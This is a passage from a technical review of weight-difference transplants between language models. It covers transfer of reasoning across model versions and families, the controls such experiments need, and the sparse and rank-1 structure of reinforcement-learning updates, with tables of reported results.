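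Crisostomi merged an English mathematics model with versions of Mistral-7B for other languages and reported accuracy 10–20% above both parents on translated GSM8K problems. An answer counted only if it was correct and in the target language. Each parent was likely to fail one of those conditions, so a merge could beat both without reasoning better than the mathematics model. The solutions were also ordinary short ones, and a search procedure had tuned the merge proportions.

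### Across model versions

Repeating all the later training for each new pretrained model is expensive, so Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tested whether the weight difference from one version works in the next or previous one. They subtracted the pretrained Llama 3.1 from Tülu 3.1, whose training ended with GRPO, and added the difference to the pretrained Llama 3.0. GSM8K accuracy rose from 55.6% to 85.8%, compared with 89.9% for the donor. The recovery fraction was 88% on GSM8K and 85% on the harder MATH problems.

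Those figures cover all of Tülu's post-training, including SFT and training on human-style preferences between answers, and Tülu is an instruct model that doesn't write very long chains of thought. Lin and colleagues' results for the earlier Tülu 3 roughly separate the stages, because they transplanted the weight difference from before the final reinforcement learning and from after it. That last stage raised the donor's GSM8K score by 3.8 points and the recipient's by 4.0. On MATH, it raised the donor's score by 1.0 point and lowered the recipient's by 0.5. The effect of reinforcement learning seems to transfer on GSM8K, where the donor clearly improved, but these changes are small.

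Swapping the weight differences between Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1 shows that the MATH score depends mainly on which difference a pretrained model receives. The two pretrained models score within two points of each other before either difference is added. With the difference from version 3.0's instruct training, Llama 3.0 scores 28.8% and Llama 3.1 scores 29.9%. With the difference from version 3.1's, they score 44.7% and 50.3%. Meta's later training therefore contributed something that its earlier training had not. It may have made better use of the pretrained model's abilities or added new ones.

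Lin and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on OLMo 2 7B, for which AI2 published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. Pretraining had a long first stage on general web text and a short second stage with more science and mathematics. They fine-tuned five checkpoints on the same 220,000 mathematics examples and added each weight difference to the other checkpoints. The table gives GSM8K accuracy for two of the checkpoints that received the differences.

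| Source of the weight difference | Added to end of stage 1 | Added to end of stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 65.5% |
| Early stage 1 | 32.0% | 19.6% |
| Middle of stage 1 | 39.8% | 17.3% |
| End of stage 1 | 60.4% (own fine-tuning) | 70.3% |
| Middle of stage 2 | 22.6% | 77.1% |
| End of stage 2 | 24.0% | 75.5% (own fine-tuning) |

Transplants help when the donor and recipient come from the same stage. Differences from the second stage don't help a first-stage model, and differences from the early or middle first stage ruin the finished model. Lin and colleagues conclude that the recipient has to be strong enough to use a transplant, and that donor and recipient need to be close in weight space, within a linearly connected region. They didn't report the loss along the lines between the checkpoints, so the connection to loss barriers is an inference.

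The first conclusion would fit the view that reasoning training relies on what the recipient already has. In another of their experiments, adding the weight difference from OLMo 2's full post-training gave a recovery fraction of 88% in a checkpoint from the second stage and 26% in one from the end of the first stage. It gave no recovery in a checkpoint that still answered general-knowledge questions at chance.

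But the table above supports the explanation based on distance at least as well. The finished model is the strongest recipient, yet the early weight differences took it from 65.5% to below 20%. Fine-tuning the model from the end of the first stage brings it to 60.4%, so it can learn from these examples, but the second-stage difference doesn't help it at all. A transplant may therefore fail only because the weight difference doesn't fit the recipient's weights, whatever abilities the recipient has. Llama 3.0 and 3.1 are probably much more closely related than their version numbers suggest.

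### The recovery fractions compared

The figure of 88% appears four times below by coincidence, since the experiments used different tests and different gaps. The fraction is unstable when the donor is barely ahead of the recipient. In Zbeeb and colleagues' experiment, it exceeds 150% at 1.5B, where the donor leads by 1.7 points.

| Experiment | Donor | Recipient | Ancestry | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
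| Horoi and colleagues | Nemotron-Nano minus Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Tülu 3 8B | Separate branches from Llama-3.1-8B | 88% on six tests (91% with weight alignment) |
| Zbeeb and colleagues | Qwen2.5 GRPO minus SFT | Qwen2.5-Instruct | Same family, order of training unclear | Not meaningful, as the donor is barely ahead |
| Tang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after reinforcement learning minus after SFT | Same starting model after SFT on new documents | Same starting checkpoint | 88% of the gain from direct training on LooGLE |
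| Yang, Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, kept whole | Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B, filtered | Related through Qwen2.5 | 59% on AIME 2024 |
| Oguchi and colleagues | s1-32B minus Qwen 32B | EZO 32B (Japanese) | Same family | 120% in Japanese and 129% in English on AIME 2024, loosely graded |
| Lin and colleagues | Tülu 3.1 minus Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.0 8B | Successive versions | 88% on GSM8K |
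| Lin and colleagues | OLMo 2 7B Instruct minus OLMo 2 7B | Earlier OLMo 2 checkpoints | Same pretraining run | 88% from stage 2 and 26% from the end of stage 1, on GSM8K |

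## Does a successful transplant show a separable skill?

A high score after a transplant does not by itself show that reasoning is a separable skill. The transplanted model is also the donor reasoning model with some weights changed, and if the changes are small, it would probably reason well anyway. Most transplant papers leave out the measurements needed to tell these two explanations apart. The experiment with the most thorough controls moved part of a reinforcement-learning update into vision-language models. Their scores rose, but the transplant was only a twentieth of full strength, and their answers did not get longer.

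### One sum with two descriptions

The order of addition in a transplant doesn't matter, so

θ_T + (θ_R − θ_B) = θ_R + (θ_T − θ_B)

The left side is a recipient that gains reasoning training. The right side is the finished reasoning model plus the recipient's displacement, θ_T − θ_B, which is the full difference between the recipient and the donor's starting checkpoint. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, use the same rearrangement for beliefs. They train a base model on documents about an invented reality and add the resulting weight change to the post-trained version of that model. As they point out, this gives the retrained base model plus the existing post-training update.

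A toy model shows why the size of the displacement matters. In the earlier two-weight example, θ_B = (2, 5) and θ_R = (4, 4). If the model's output is the product of its two weights, neither weight has an effect independent of the other. The table shows the result of adding the weight difference, (2, −1), to three starting points.

| Starting point | Displacement | After the addition | Distance from θ_R | Output | Gain |
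|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ_B = (2, 5) | none | (4, 4) | 0 | 10 → 16 | 6 |
| Near recipient (2.1, 5.2) | (0.1, 0.2) | (4.1, 4.2) | 0.22 | 10.92 → 17.22 | 6.3 |
| Far recipient (8, 13) | (6, 8) | (10, 12) | 10 | 104 → 120 | 16 |

Nothing in this model is separable, but the near recipient gains almost exactly what the donor gained, so the change looks like a portable component. The dependence between the weights becomes apparent only in the far recipient.

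The same holds for any smooth output. Write δ for the donor's weight difference and ε for the recipient's displacement. The recipient's gain can differ from the donor's by at most

‖δ‖ ‖ε‖ M

where M is the greatest curvature of the output in the region that the two changes span. (In the toy model M is 1, so the limit is 0.5 for the near recipient and 22.4 for the far one. The actual differences are 0.3 and 10.) As ε shrinks, the two gains have to match, whatever the training built. Only a recipient with a large displacement can test whether the skill is separable.

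### Tülu 3 with reasoning, or Nemotron-Nano with a small change?

For the transplant with the 88% recovery fraction, the identity reads

Tülu 3 + (Nemotron-Nano − Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) = Nemotron-Nano + (Tülu 3 − Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct)

Read from the right-hand side, the result is a loss. Adding the difference between two instruct models cost Nemotron-Nano 5.7 points on average.

Horoi and colleagues did not report the size of either difference. The only indication they give is that alignment moved no neurons, which they attribute to the models not having diverged enough. That is consistent with a small difference, but neurons would probably also stay in place if the difference were fairly large.

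Anyone with the checkpoints could compute the two sizes, but they would also need a standard for what counts as small. One way to set it is to add other displacements of the same size to Nemotron-Nano, such as differences between other instruct models built on Llama 3.1. If Nemotron-Nano's mathematics scores hardly changed, the transplant would provide little evidence about separability.

If the transplant is Tülu 3 plus a skill, it should also do well where Tülu 3 beats Nemotron-Nano. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems posed as short stories, Tülu 3 scored 43.0% and Nemotron-Nano 33.9%. The transplant scored 37.3%, so it kept about a third of Tülu 3's lead. On IFEval, the parents scored 83.5% and 79.0% but the transplant scored only 59.7%, which neither description of the sum predicts. Part of that drop could come from misplaced reasoning text, as in the Qwen3 mixes. Aligning the models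 by their activity restored the IFEval score to 80.1% but cut the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, to 12.5%, while both parents scored around 30%. Each figure comes from a single run, but together they suggest that the two changes interfere with each other outside mathematics.

### Following individual problems

Averages can hide what a recipient loses. In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems instead. In each of six sets of models, they copied a block of neighbouring layers from the reasoning model into its instruct sibling. This replaces the recipient's weights rather than adding a weight difference to them. They placed the block where reasoning training had most changed how the layers' activity relates to the rest of the model.

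The hybrids still solved 91.9% of the problems that the instruct models had solved, and 18.1% of the problems those models had failed. With blocks of the same width elsewhere in the network, the figures were 82.2% and 10.0%. The average gain in accuracy was modest, between 3.2 and 5.1 points on three mathematics tests.

Lee and colleagues also measured how much each hybrid behaved like its donor. They compared the probabilities that the instruct model and the reasoning model assigned to the hybrid's solutions, on a scale from 0 for the instruct model to 1 for the reasoning model. Two hybrids scored between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other four stayed below 0.4. A transplant that was only a slightly changed donor would score close to 1, so the same measurement would help show whether this describes the Tülu 3 transplant.

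Nutter and colleagues found that their transplant raised Qwen3-14B's belief in the invented entities from 25% to 98% and lowered its average on tests of capability and tool use from 80.7% to 77.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the belief transferred just as fully, but much less of the behavior did. The model's score for behaving as the documents described rose only from 27 to 43, compared with 75 when they trained the post-trained model directly.

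They also built the model that a transplant is supposed to approximate, by training on the documents before instruction tuning. On several measures of coherence, the transplant came closer to that model than direct training did. The equivalent for reasoning would be to put Tülu 3 itself through Nvidia's reasoning training and compare the result with the transplant.

### Moving the recipient further from the donor

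A third test, based on the toy model, is to repeat the transplant with recipients at increasing distances from the donor. The OLMo 2 transplants by Lin and colleagues, which add weight differences from earlier checkpoints to the final one, come close to this. The table compares each transplanted model's scores with those of its fine-tuned source model because, by the identity, the transplanted model is the source model plus the weight changes from later pretraining.

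| Source of the weight difference | GSM8K: fine-tuned source | GSM8K: transplant | MATH-500: fine-tuned source | MATH-500: transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (final checkpoint alone) | | 65.5% | | 16.6% |
| Early stage 1 | 45.1% | 19.6% | 13.4% | 15.6% |
| Middle of stage 1 | 50.7% | 17.3% | 17.6% | 14.4% |
| End of stage 1 | 60.4% | 70.3% | 21.6% | 27.8% |
| Middle of stage 2 | 75.7% | 77.1% | 31.4% | 34.2% |

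The best transplant, in the last row, is the least informative. The fine-tuned source already scored 75.7% on GSM8K, and a little more pretraining raised the score only to 77.1%. A model whose performance is robust to small weight changes would give the same result.

The transplant from the end of stage 1 beats both the fine-tuned source and the unmodified recipient on both tests, which tolerance can't explain. The second stage of pretraining and the fine-tuning must each have contributed, and their contributions partly added up. On GSM8K, the transplant achieved 48% of the gain from fine-tuning the final checkpoint directly, and on MATH-500 it achieved 68%.

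The transplant breaks down on GSM8K when the source checkpoint comes from further back in training, so the effect of this fine-tuning is separable only across roughly one stage of pretraining. Lin and colleagues did not report the distance between the weights, so position in training is only a proxy for it. The fine-tuning data consisted of ordinary worked solutions without long chains of thought.

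### Separating the reinforcement-learning update from earlier differences

*Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning*, from October 2026, deals with a similar mixture in vision-language models. Developers build such a model by training a language model further to handle images. Interpolating between its language weights and those of a text-only reasoning model changes two things at once:

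θ_R − θ_T = (θ_B − θ_T) + (θ_R − θ_B)

The second bracket is what reinforcement learning changed. The first is the mismatch between donor and recipient that existed before it, which is the displacement from the identity with its sign reversed. The researchers gave each part its own strength:

θ = θ_T + a(θ_B − θ_T) + bZ

Here Z is either the full reinforcement-learning update or a selected part of it. Setting a and b to the same value gives ordinary interpolation when Z is the full update. Setting a to 0 gives a scaled transplant.

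The researchers used singular value decomposition to select the part of the update to keep. For each weight matrix, they kept only the rank-1 component and scaled it up to the size of that matrix's whole update. In the main Qwen experiment, this component typically held 18% of the update's squared size, so they enlarged it about 2.4 times.

They used three recipients of about 8 billion parameters, built on Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral. For each one, they trained a donor from a language model of the same family, using a method related to GRPO on 17,000 mathematics problems. They saved the donor's exact starting checkpoint, so they knew θ_B for certain, which is often not possible with published models. They changed only the attention and feed-forward matrices of the language part. The best strength for the Qwen model on a separate set of validation questions was 0.05, and they used that value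 for the other two models as well.

These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. The first three tests consist of mathematics problems with figures, and MMStar covers visual questions more broadly.

| Added to the recipient | a | b | MathVista | MathVerse | DynaMath | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 75.0% | 42.0% | 65.0% | 54.8% |
| Earlier mismatch only | 0.05 | 0 | 74.7% | 41.5% | 64.7% | 54.1% |
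| Full update only | 0 | 0.05 | 76.1% | 44.5% | 65.7% | 54.7% |
| Selected update only | 0 | 0.05 | 79.2% | 50.2% | 69.1% | 58.8% |
| Mismatch and full update | 0.05 | 0.05 | 76.7% | 45.3% | 66.1% | 55.9% |
| Mismatch and selected update | 0.05 | 0.05 | 81.0% | 52.0% | 70.1% | 59.7% |
| Mismatch and random direction (mean of ten) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 74.1% | 40.9% | 64.1% | 53.1% |
| Mismatch and smallest direction | 0.05 | 0.05 | 73.1% | 39.6% | 62.9% | 52.3% |

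Adding the earlier mismatch alone slightly lowers every score, so it can't be the source of the gains. The reinforcement-learning update can be, although the full version adds little by itself. The selected version adds much more, while random directions of the same size slightly lower the scores. On MathVision, a fifth test, adding both the selected update and the mismatch raised accuracy from 37.5% to 49.0%.

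The other two recipients gained less. With the selected update, MathVista accuracy rose from 37.4% to 42.2% for the Llama model and from 51.8% to 54.0% for the Mistral model. Across all three models and five tests, the selected update beat the full one in 12 of 15 comparisons.

Several further checks support the main result. Retraining the Qwen donor with three different seeds gave advantages over the full update of 4.1, 4.3 and 4.0 points on MathVista. Donors from later in training transferred more, with 77.9% for an early checkpoint, 79.9% for a middle one and 81.0% for a late one. Formatting explains only a small part of the advantage. The selected version solved 83 MathVista problems that the full version missed. In 18 of those, the full version repeated itself, ran out of space or gave an answer the parser couldn't read. The other 65 were ordinary mistakes, which is still more than the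 40 problems that only the full version solved.

### What moved into the vision-language models

At a strength of 0.05, the new model stays very close to the recipient, so it can't owe its gains to being a slightly altered copy of the donor. In that respect, this is better evidence of a portable change than the Tülu 3 result. Replacing all of the recipient's language weights with the donor's cut MathVista accuracy to 61.0%.

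The transplant is weaker evidence about long reasoning. The selected update made the recipient more accurate, but its average answer length on MathVista fell from 460 tokens to 430. The update may have improved the model's approach to short solutions or reduced small mistakes.

The paper also reports no full-strength transplant of the complete update. The closest test uses the rank-1 component without enlargement, with the mismatch held at 0.05. MathVista accuracy was 78.5% when the researchers added half of this component, 77.8% with all of it and 74.9% with twice as much.

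The benefit is clearly not exclusive to reinforcement learning, as the researchers acknowledge. They also tested weight differences from SFT and two forms of distillation. With the full differences, all three scored slightly higher on MathVista (77.1% to 77.6%) than reinforcement learning did (76.7%). Reinforcement learning came out ahead only after the selection and enlargement, at 81.0% against 78.0% for SFT and 79.8% for the better form of distillation. Some of that ordering could reflect the sizes of the four differences, which the researchers didn't equalize.

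Another check suggests that the scores may be noisy. When a and b are equal, θ_B cancels out, like the reference point in the earlier formula for mixes, so changing it should not affect the full version. Yet the full version's listed MathVista score is 76.7% with the actual starting checkpoint and 75.6% with an earlier one, both at a strength of 0.05. Unless the researchers replaced θ_B in only one of the two brackets, those are two scores for the same model, and the gap between them is as large as the 1.1-point gain from the full update alone. The selected update's gains are several times larger, so noise of that size would not erase them.

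### Controls for a convincing transplant

A transplant experiment needs several controls before a gain counts as evidence of a transferred skill. The table lists each control and what researchers did about it in the main reasoning experiments.

| Control | Explanation it rules out | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector of equal size in every matrix | Any change of that size would help | *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning*, with ten random directions |
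| Shuffled vector, with the same entries in random places within each matrix | The gain depends on how large and uneven the entries are, wherever they sit | None of them |
| SFT vector of equal size | Any further training on similar problems would help, for example by tidying the answers | None of them (*Selective Transfer* used SFT vectors but did not match their size) |
| The same prompt and answer parser throughout | A new instruction, or answers that are easier to read, produced the gain | *Selective Transfer* checked 200 parsed answers per model by hand |
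| Several seeds | Luck in sampling answers or in training the donor | Horoi and colleagues ran eight evaluations, and *Selective Transfer* trained three donors |

None of these experiments ran the full set, and the Tülu 3 transplant had no control vectors at all.

Random vectors are the most common control, and they almost never help. *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) adds vectors from a language model to a vision-language model's activations instead of its weights. Random vectors of the same size lowered the average score of one model, InternVL2.5, from 67.8% to 66.1%. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) moves weight differences between image models, and random vectors with the same mean and spread did little or no better than adding nothing. This is expected, because random directions are nearly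 perpendicular to any useful one. Beating a random vector shows that the direction matters, but not that it has anything to do with reasoning.

A harder test is to transplant a vector from real training on the wrong content. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) includes this test for the ability to show which parts of an image drove a prediction. The researchers also trained a donor on scrambled explanations, with the same starting weights and settings, and included an ordinary fine-tuning vector of matched size. For reasoning, the equivalent would be a donor trained with random rewards, or on solutions paired with the wrong problems.

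Zbeeb and colleagues report a result that serves as an informal version of this control. A vector from reinforcement learning on programming raised GSM8K accuracy by 2.1 points, compared with 2.6 points for the mathematics vector alone at the smaller model size. They interpret this as a sign that reasoning is general across domains. However, the results would look much the same if both vectors mainly made the answers tidier. A size-matched SFT vector could help distinguish between these explanations.

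Their subtraction test also shows why the prompt has to stay fixed. Unlike the baseline, the model with the vector subtracted was told to think step by step, so its lower score could come from the change in weights, the change in prompt, or both.

When a transplant makes answers longer, experiments need a separate control for length. Lee and colleagues forced five unmodified instruct models to keep writing until they reached one of two set lengths. On 87 problems from MATH, the hybrids beat both forced versions in three cases, but the shorter forced version beat the hybrid in the other two. On the AIME, the hybrids did better in four of five cases, and the fifth model solved almost no problems either way. Longer answers alone can therefore match a transplant on easier problems, but on harder ones the copied weights usually improved accuracy more than extra length did.

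## Which parts of the weight difference matter?

No small, fixed part of the weight difference seems to carry reasoning. Distillation changes almost every weight, while reinforcement learning makes changes so small that many weights keep the same stored values. A single direction in each matrix can reproduce most of what reinforcement learning adds, but only when it is scaled up several-fold. On short problems, training a random 1% of the weights can work about as well as training all of them.

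### Dense differences and sparse ones

The instruct–reasoning difference that Lan and colleagues measured is large (7.9% of the size of the instruct model's weights for the Qwen3-4B pair and 3.8% for the 30B pair) and dense. When they sorted its entries by size, the squared entries added up much as they would for random draws from a bell curve, where the largest tenth holds 44% of the total squared size and the largest half holds 93%. No small group of weights therefore holds nearly all of the change.

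Lan and colleagues then tried DARE, which drops random entries of the difference and enlarges the rest to compensate. Other researchers had dropped 99% of the difference in ordinary fine-tuned models without losing performance, but dropping only half in the Qwen3 models destroyed nearly all language ability. Lan and colleagues take this as a sign that a sparse subset can't easily replace the full difference.

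The test may reveal more about noise than about reasoning. Suppose the method drops each entry with probability p and divides the survivors by 1 − p. An entry δ then becomes either 0 or δ/(1 − p). Its average is still δ, but across the whole model the method adds random noise of size

‖δ‖ √(p/(1 − p))

At p = 0.5, the noise is as large as the weight difference, which is 7.9% of the size of the weights for the 4B pair. At p = 0.99, the noise is ten times as large as the difference. The difference is only 0.6% in the successful merges that Lan and colleagues used for comparison, so the noise there would be about 6%. The two tests may therefore have added similar amounts of noise. The size of the noise can't be the whole explanation, because the 30B pair would get only 3.8%, and Lan and colleagues describe the same collapse for their models generally.

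Still, both endpoints write fluently, and so does the mix at λ = 0.5, which halves every entry instead of dropping half of them. The collapse shows that these models tolerate random changes badly, but it doesn't show that reasoning needs every entry. One of Lan and colleagues' three arbitrary recipes copies weights from the reasoning model into the instruct model only where the two differ most, and it gave trade-offs similar to those of averaging. A subset of the largest entries may therefore work where a random subset fails.

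Studies of RLVR seem to contradict the view that the difference is dense. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared published models with the checkpoints they came from and counted the unchanged weights.

| Starting checkpoint | Further training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Distillation from R1 | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT on mathematics (two models) | 12.1% and 60.4% |
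| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO on mathematics or code (four models) | 70.3% to 77.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SFT on mathematics (two models) | 3.2% and 21.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning on mathematics (three models) | 46.5% to 85.7% |

DeepSeek's 1.5B model resolves most of the conflict. Distillation turned it into a reasoning model and changed 97.2% of its weights. When other developers trained it further with reinforcement learning, at least 70% of the weights did not change. The dense and sparse changes thus come from different kinds of training, which are often applied one after the other. The Qwen3 pairs probably belong with distillation, since Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* that the smaller Qwen3 models acquired reasoning by distillation from larger ones.

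The kind of training does not fully determine how many weights change, since one SFT model in the table had a larger share of unchanged weights than one of the reinforcement-learning models. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a closer comparison of two models that other researchers trained from Qwen3-14B-Base to similar performance in mathematics. SFT left 18.8% of the weights unchanged, and reinforcement learning left 68.3%.

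### What counts as an unchanged weight

Developers usually release models in bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits. The gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number, from about 0.0000076 for a weight of 0.001 to about 0.00012 for a weight of 0.02. Reinforcement learning often uses a learning rate of 0.000001, and the AdamW optimiser moves each weight by roughly that much per step. A weight of 0.02 may therefore need about 60 steps in the same direction before its stored value changes. The training software tracks each weight at higher precision, so small steps can add up even while the stored value stays the same.

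The result also depends on the threshold. Wu, Li and colleagues counted a weight as changed if it had moved by more than 0.00001. Zhu and colleagues explain why a fixed threshold is unreliable. If a weight goes from 0.000001 to 0.000002, it has doubled, and bfloat16 stores the two values as different numbers, but the change is too small to count. They instead treat a weight as unchanged if

|w′ − w| ≤ 0.001 × max(|w|, |w′|)

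where w and w′ are its values before and after training. Two different bfloat16 numbers always differ by more than 0.39%, so a weight passes this test only if its stored value is exactly the same.

Under the stricter test, the share of unchanged weights falls from 77.4% to 53.8% for DeepScaleR and from 70.3% to 45.5% for DeepCoder, two models that developers trained from DeepSeek's 1.5B model with GRPO. Across all the reinforcement-learning models that Zhu and colleagues examined, the share ranges from 36% to 92%, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for SFT and distillation. Both papers list 2.8% for the R1 distillation, perhaps because most of its changes are large enough for both tests to detect.

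When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They also cite a study in which storing the weights at higher precision removed most of it. Many "unchanged" weights had therefore changed, but by too little to alter their stored values, so the updates from reinforcement learning are better described as small than as sparse. The changes lost to rounding can't be essential, though, because a released bfloat16 model performs well without them.

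### Grafting some of the layers

Wu and colleagues tested which parts of the Qwen3-4B difference matter by mixing only some of the model's 36 layers at λ = 0.8 and leaving the others at their instruct values. The table gives results on the 2025 AIME. The second column is the average λ over all 36 layers, which is 0.27 if a third of them are mixed.

| Layers mixed | Average λ | Mean@64 | Pass@64 | Average tokens | Marker rate |
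|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (instruct model) | 0 | 46.6% | 76.7% | 15,097 | 0.0% |
| 1–12 | 0.27 | 42.5% | 80.0% | 32,151 | 0.0% |
| 13–24 | 0.27 | 54.7% | 86.7% | 20,679 | 10.6% |
| 25–36 | 0.27 | 51.4% | 80.0% | 14,987 | 31.2% |
| 1–24 | 0.53 | 59.1% | 93.3% | 18,044 | 48.1% |
| 13–36 | 0.53 | 69.5% | 90.0% | 13,159 | 100.0% |
| All 36 | 0.8 | 80.5% | 93.3% | 17,574 | 99.9% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning pattern is mostly in the middle and later layers, and that no single third of the layers produces any thinking behaviour. Their figures contradict the second claim, since the last third alone produces the marker in 31.2% of responses and the middle third alone raises accuracy by 8 points.

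The effect of mixing some layers also depends strongly on which others are mixed. Mixing each third of the layers separately changes accuracy by −4.1, +8.1 and +4.8 points, which adds up to 8.8, but mixing all three together adds 33.9. About three quarters of the gain appears only when at least two of the thirds are mixed together. The early layers show this most clearly. Mixing them alone lowers accuracy and doubles the length of the answers, but adding them to the other two thirds raises accuracy by 11 points.

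Much of the variation in accuracy comes from how much of the model Wu and colleagues mixed. An even mix of all layers scores 62.5% at λ = 0.5 and 71.0% at 0.6. Mixing only the last two thirds of the layers, with an average λ of 0.53, gives a score between those two. Mixing only the middle third also scores close to an even mix with the same average λ. Whether the marker appears depends more on which layers are mixed. An even mix produces almost no markers at λ = 0.4, while changing only the last 12 layers produces them in nearly a third of responses, even though the average λ is lower. Late layers are close to the output, so they may make one particular token more likely without much contribution from the rest of the network.

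### Feed-forward layers and attention

In another test at λ = 0.8, Wu and colleagues kept one type of layer at its instruct values throughout the model. Doing this to the feed-forward layers reduced the marker rate from 99.95% to 0.68%. Doing it to the attention layers left the marker rate at 99.90% but lowered mean@64 on the AIME from 80.5% to 71.5%. They conclude that feed-forward layers make the model think in steps, while attention layers provide the knowledge it needs to think correctly.

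A simpler explanation is that feed-forward layers contain more of the weights. In Qwen3-4B, they hold about 74% of the combined feed-forward and attention weights, calculated from the model's published dimensions. Mixing only the feed-forward layers at λ = 0.8 therefore gives an average λ of 0.59 across these weights, while mixing only attention gives 0.21. The table compares both with uniform mixes of the whole model.

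| Mix | Average λ | Mean@64 | Marker rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention left out | 0.59 | 71.5% | 99.9% |
| Even mix | 0.6 | 71.0% | 100.0% |
| Feed-forward layers left out | 0.21 | | 0.7% |
| Even mix | 0.2 | 52.2% | 0.0% |

The results match almost exactly, so the amount of change can account for them without the two types of layer having different roles. The averages are a new calculation that treats the difference as equally large per weight in both types, which may not be true. Wu and colleagues would need to change equal amounts of each type to support their claim.

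The argument about feed-forward layers also depends on the marker rate, which misses responses where the model reasons but closes with the wrong token, as in the earlier IFEval example. The nine-point loss of accuracy in the attention case could mean that the model lacked knowledge, lost track of its earlier steps or made more slips.

The choice of layers can matter even when the number copied is the same. In layer-copying experiments by Lee and colleagues, copying the blocks that training had changed most worked better than copying blocks of the same size elsewhere, though the accuracy gains were modest.

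### One direction per matrix

The weight difference can also be divided by direction, using singular value decomposition. This writes the change in a weight matrix, ΔW, as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece adds σ(v·x) times a fixed vector u to the layer's output, where v·x measures how strongly the input x matches a pattern v, and σ is the piece's strength. The pieces are perpendicular to one another and ordered from strongest to weakest, and the strongest is the rank-1 component. If a matrix had only three pieces, with strengths 3, 2 and 1, the first would account for 9/14, or 64%, of the matrix's squared size. Real updates have thousands of pieces, and the first usually accounts for far less.

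Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, tested how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning this component can reproduce. For each matrix in models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, they discarded everything except the rank-1 component, enlarged it to the size of the whole update, and added it to the starting model's weights, W₀:

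W = W₀ + (‖ΔW‖ / σ₁) σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ

The resulting models averaged 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy. Cai and colleagues describe this as recovering over 99% of the gains, but they divide one accuracy by the other without subtracting the starting model's accuracy, which gives a higher figure than the fraction of the gains recovered. In one of their runs, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 62.3% on MATH-500 after 5% of its training and 81.0% at the end, so by the same measure it had already reached 77% of its final accuracy at that early point.

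In one reinforcement-learning run, the rank-1 component had 19.3% of the update's size, or under 4% of its squared size, so Cai and colleagues had to make it about five times larger. Ye and colleagues report that without this step the component is too small to have an effect. The experiment shows that moving much further in one direction can replace the whole update. In the trained model, this component has only its original size, and the other directions presumably account for much of the improvement. Cai and colleagues also tested the next-strongest directions one at a time. Several improved reasoning substantially, though less than the first, so the useful change is not confined to one direction.

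They report that the rank-1 result does not hold for SFT or ordinary distillation, and they consider this evidence that the result is distinctive of reinforcement learning. The table compares five kinds of training. In online distillation, the student model learns from a teacher's feedback on its own answers. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and DAPO is related to GRPO.

| Training | Average size of update | Rank-1 share of that size | Rank-1 model's accuracy on MATH-500, relative to full model |
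|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| Online distillation | 1.46 | 10.5% | 56.4% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4% | 62.3% |
| Reinforcement learning (DAPO) | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100.0% |

The smaller the update, the better the rank-1 model does, without exception. The 1.5% accuracy is also far below that of the distillation's starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which solved 52% of MATH-500 in Yang and colleagues' tests. The enlarged component must have damaged the model, probably because it concentrated a very large change in one direction. This result is weak evidence about whether distillation itself works through a few directions or many.

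The distillation test may have had another problem. When Cai and colleagues kept the strongest 90% of the directions, relative accuracy was still only 23.3%, although the weakest 10% should contribute almost nothing. One possible cause is that the reconstruction left out changes to other weights, such as the embeddings that represent each token.

### Is the rest of the update noise?

Ye and colleagues tested whether the other directions are needed during reinforcement learning. Every ten steps, they replaced the accumulated update with its enlarged rank-1 component and continued training. They did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, and with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K. Training rewards were lower than with ordinary GRPO, but accuracy on new problems was only slightly lower. Ye and colleagues infer that the other directions mainly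 help a model fit its training problems.

They don't consider those directions noise, though. When they sorted the pieces of an update by strength, they found one strong piece, a short steep drop, and then a nearly straight decline. They argue that such a regular pattern must come from training. But a large matrix of random numbers has almost the same pattern, without the strong first piece, so one useful direction plus random noise would explain the whole curve. That would fit the earlier finding by Wei and colleagues that a small consistent trend in training comes with much more random movement. Rank-1 models often did worse on tests of safety and general knowledge, which is better evidence that the other directions affect the model, although the enlargement itself could have caused some of the drop.

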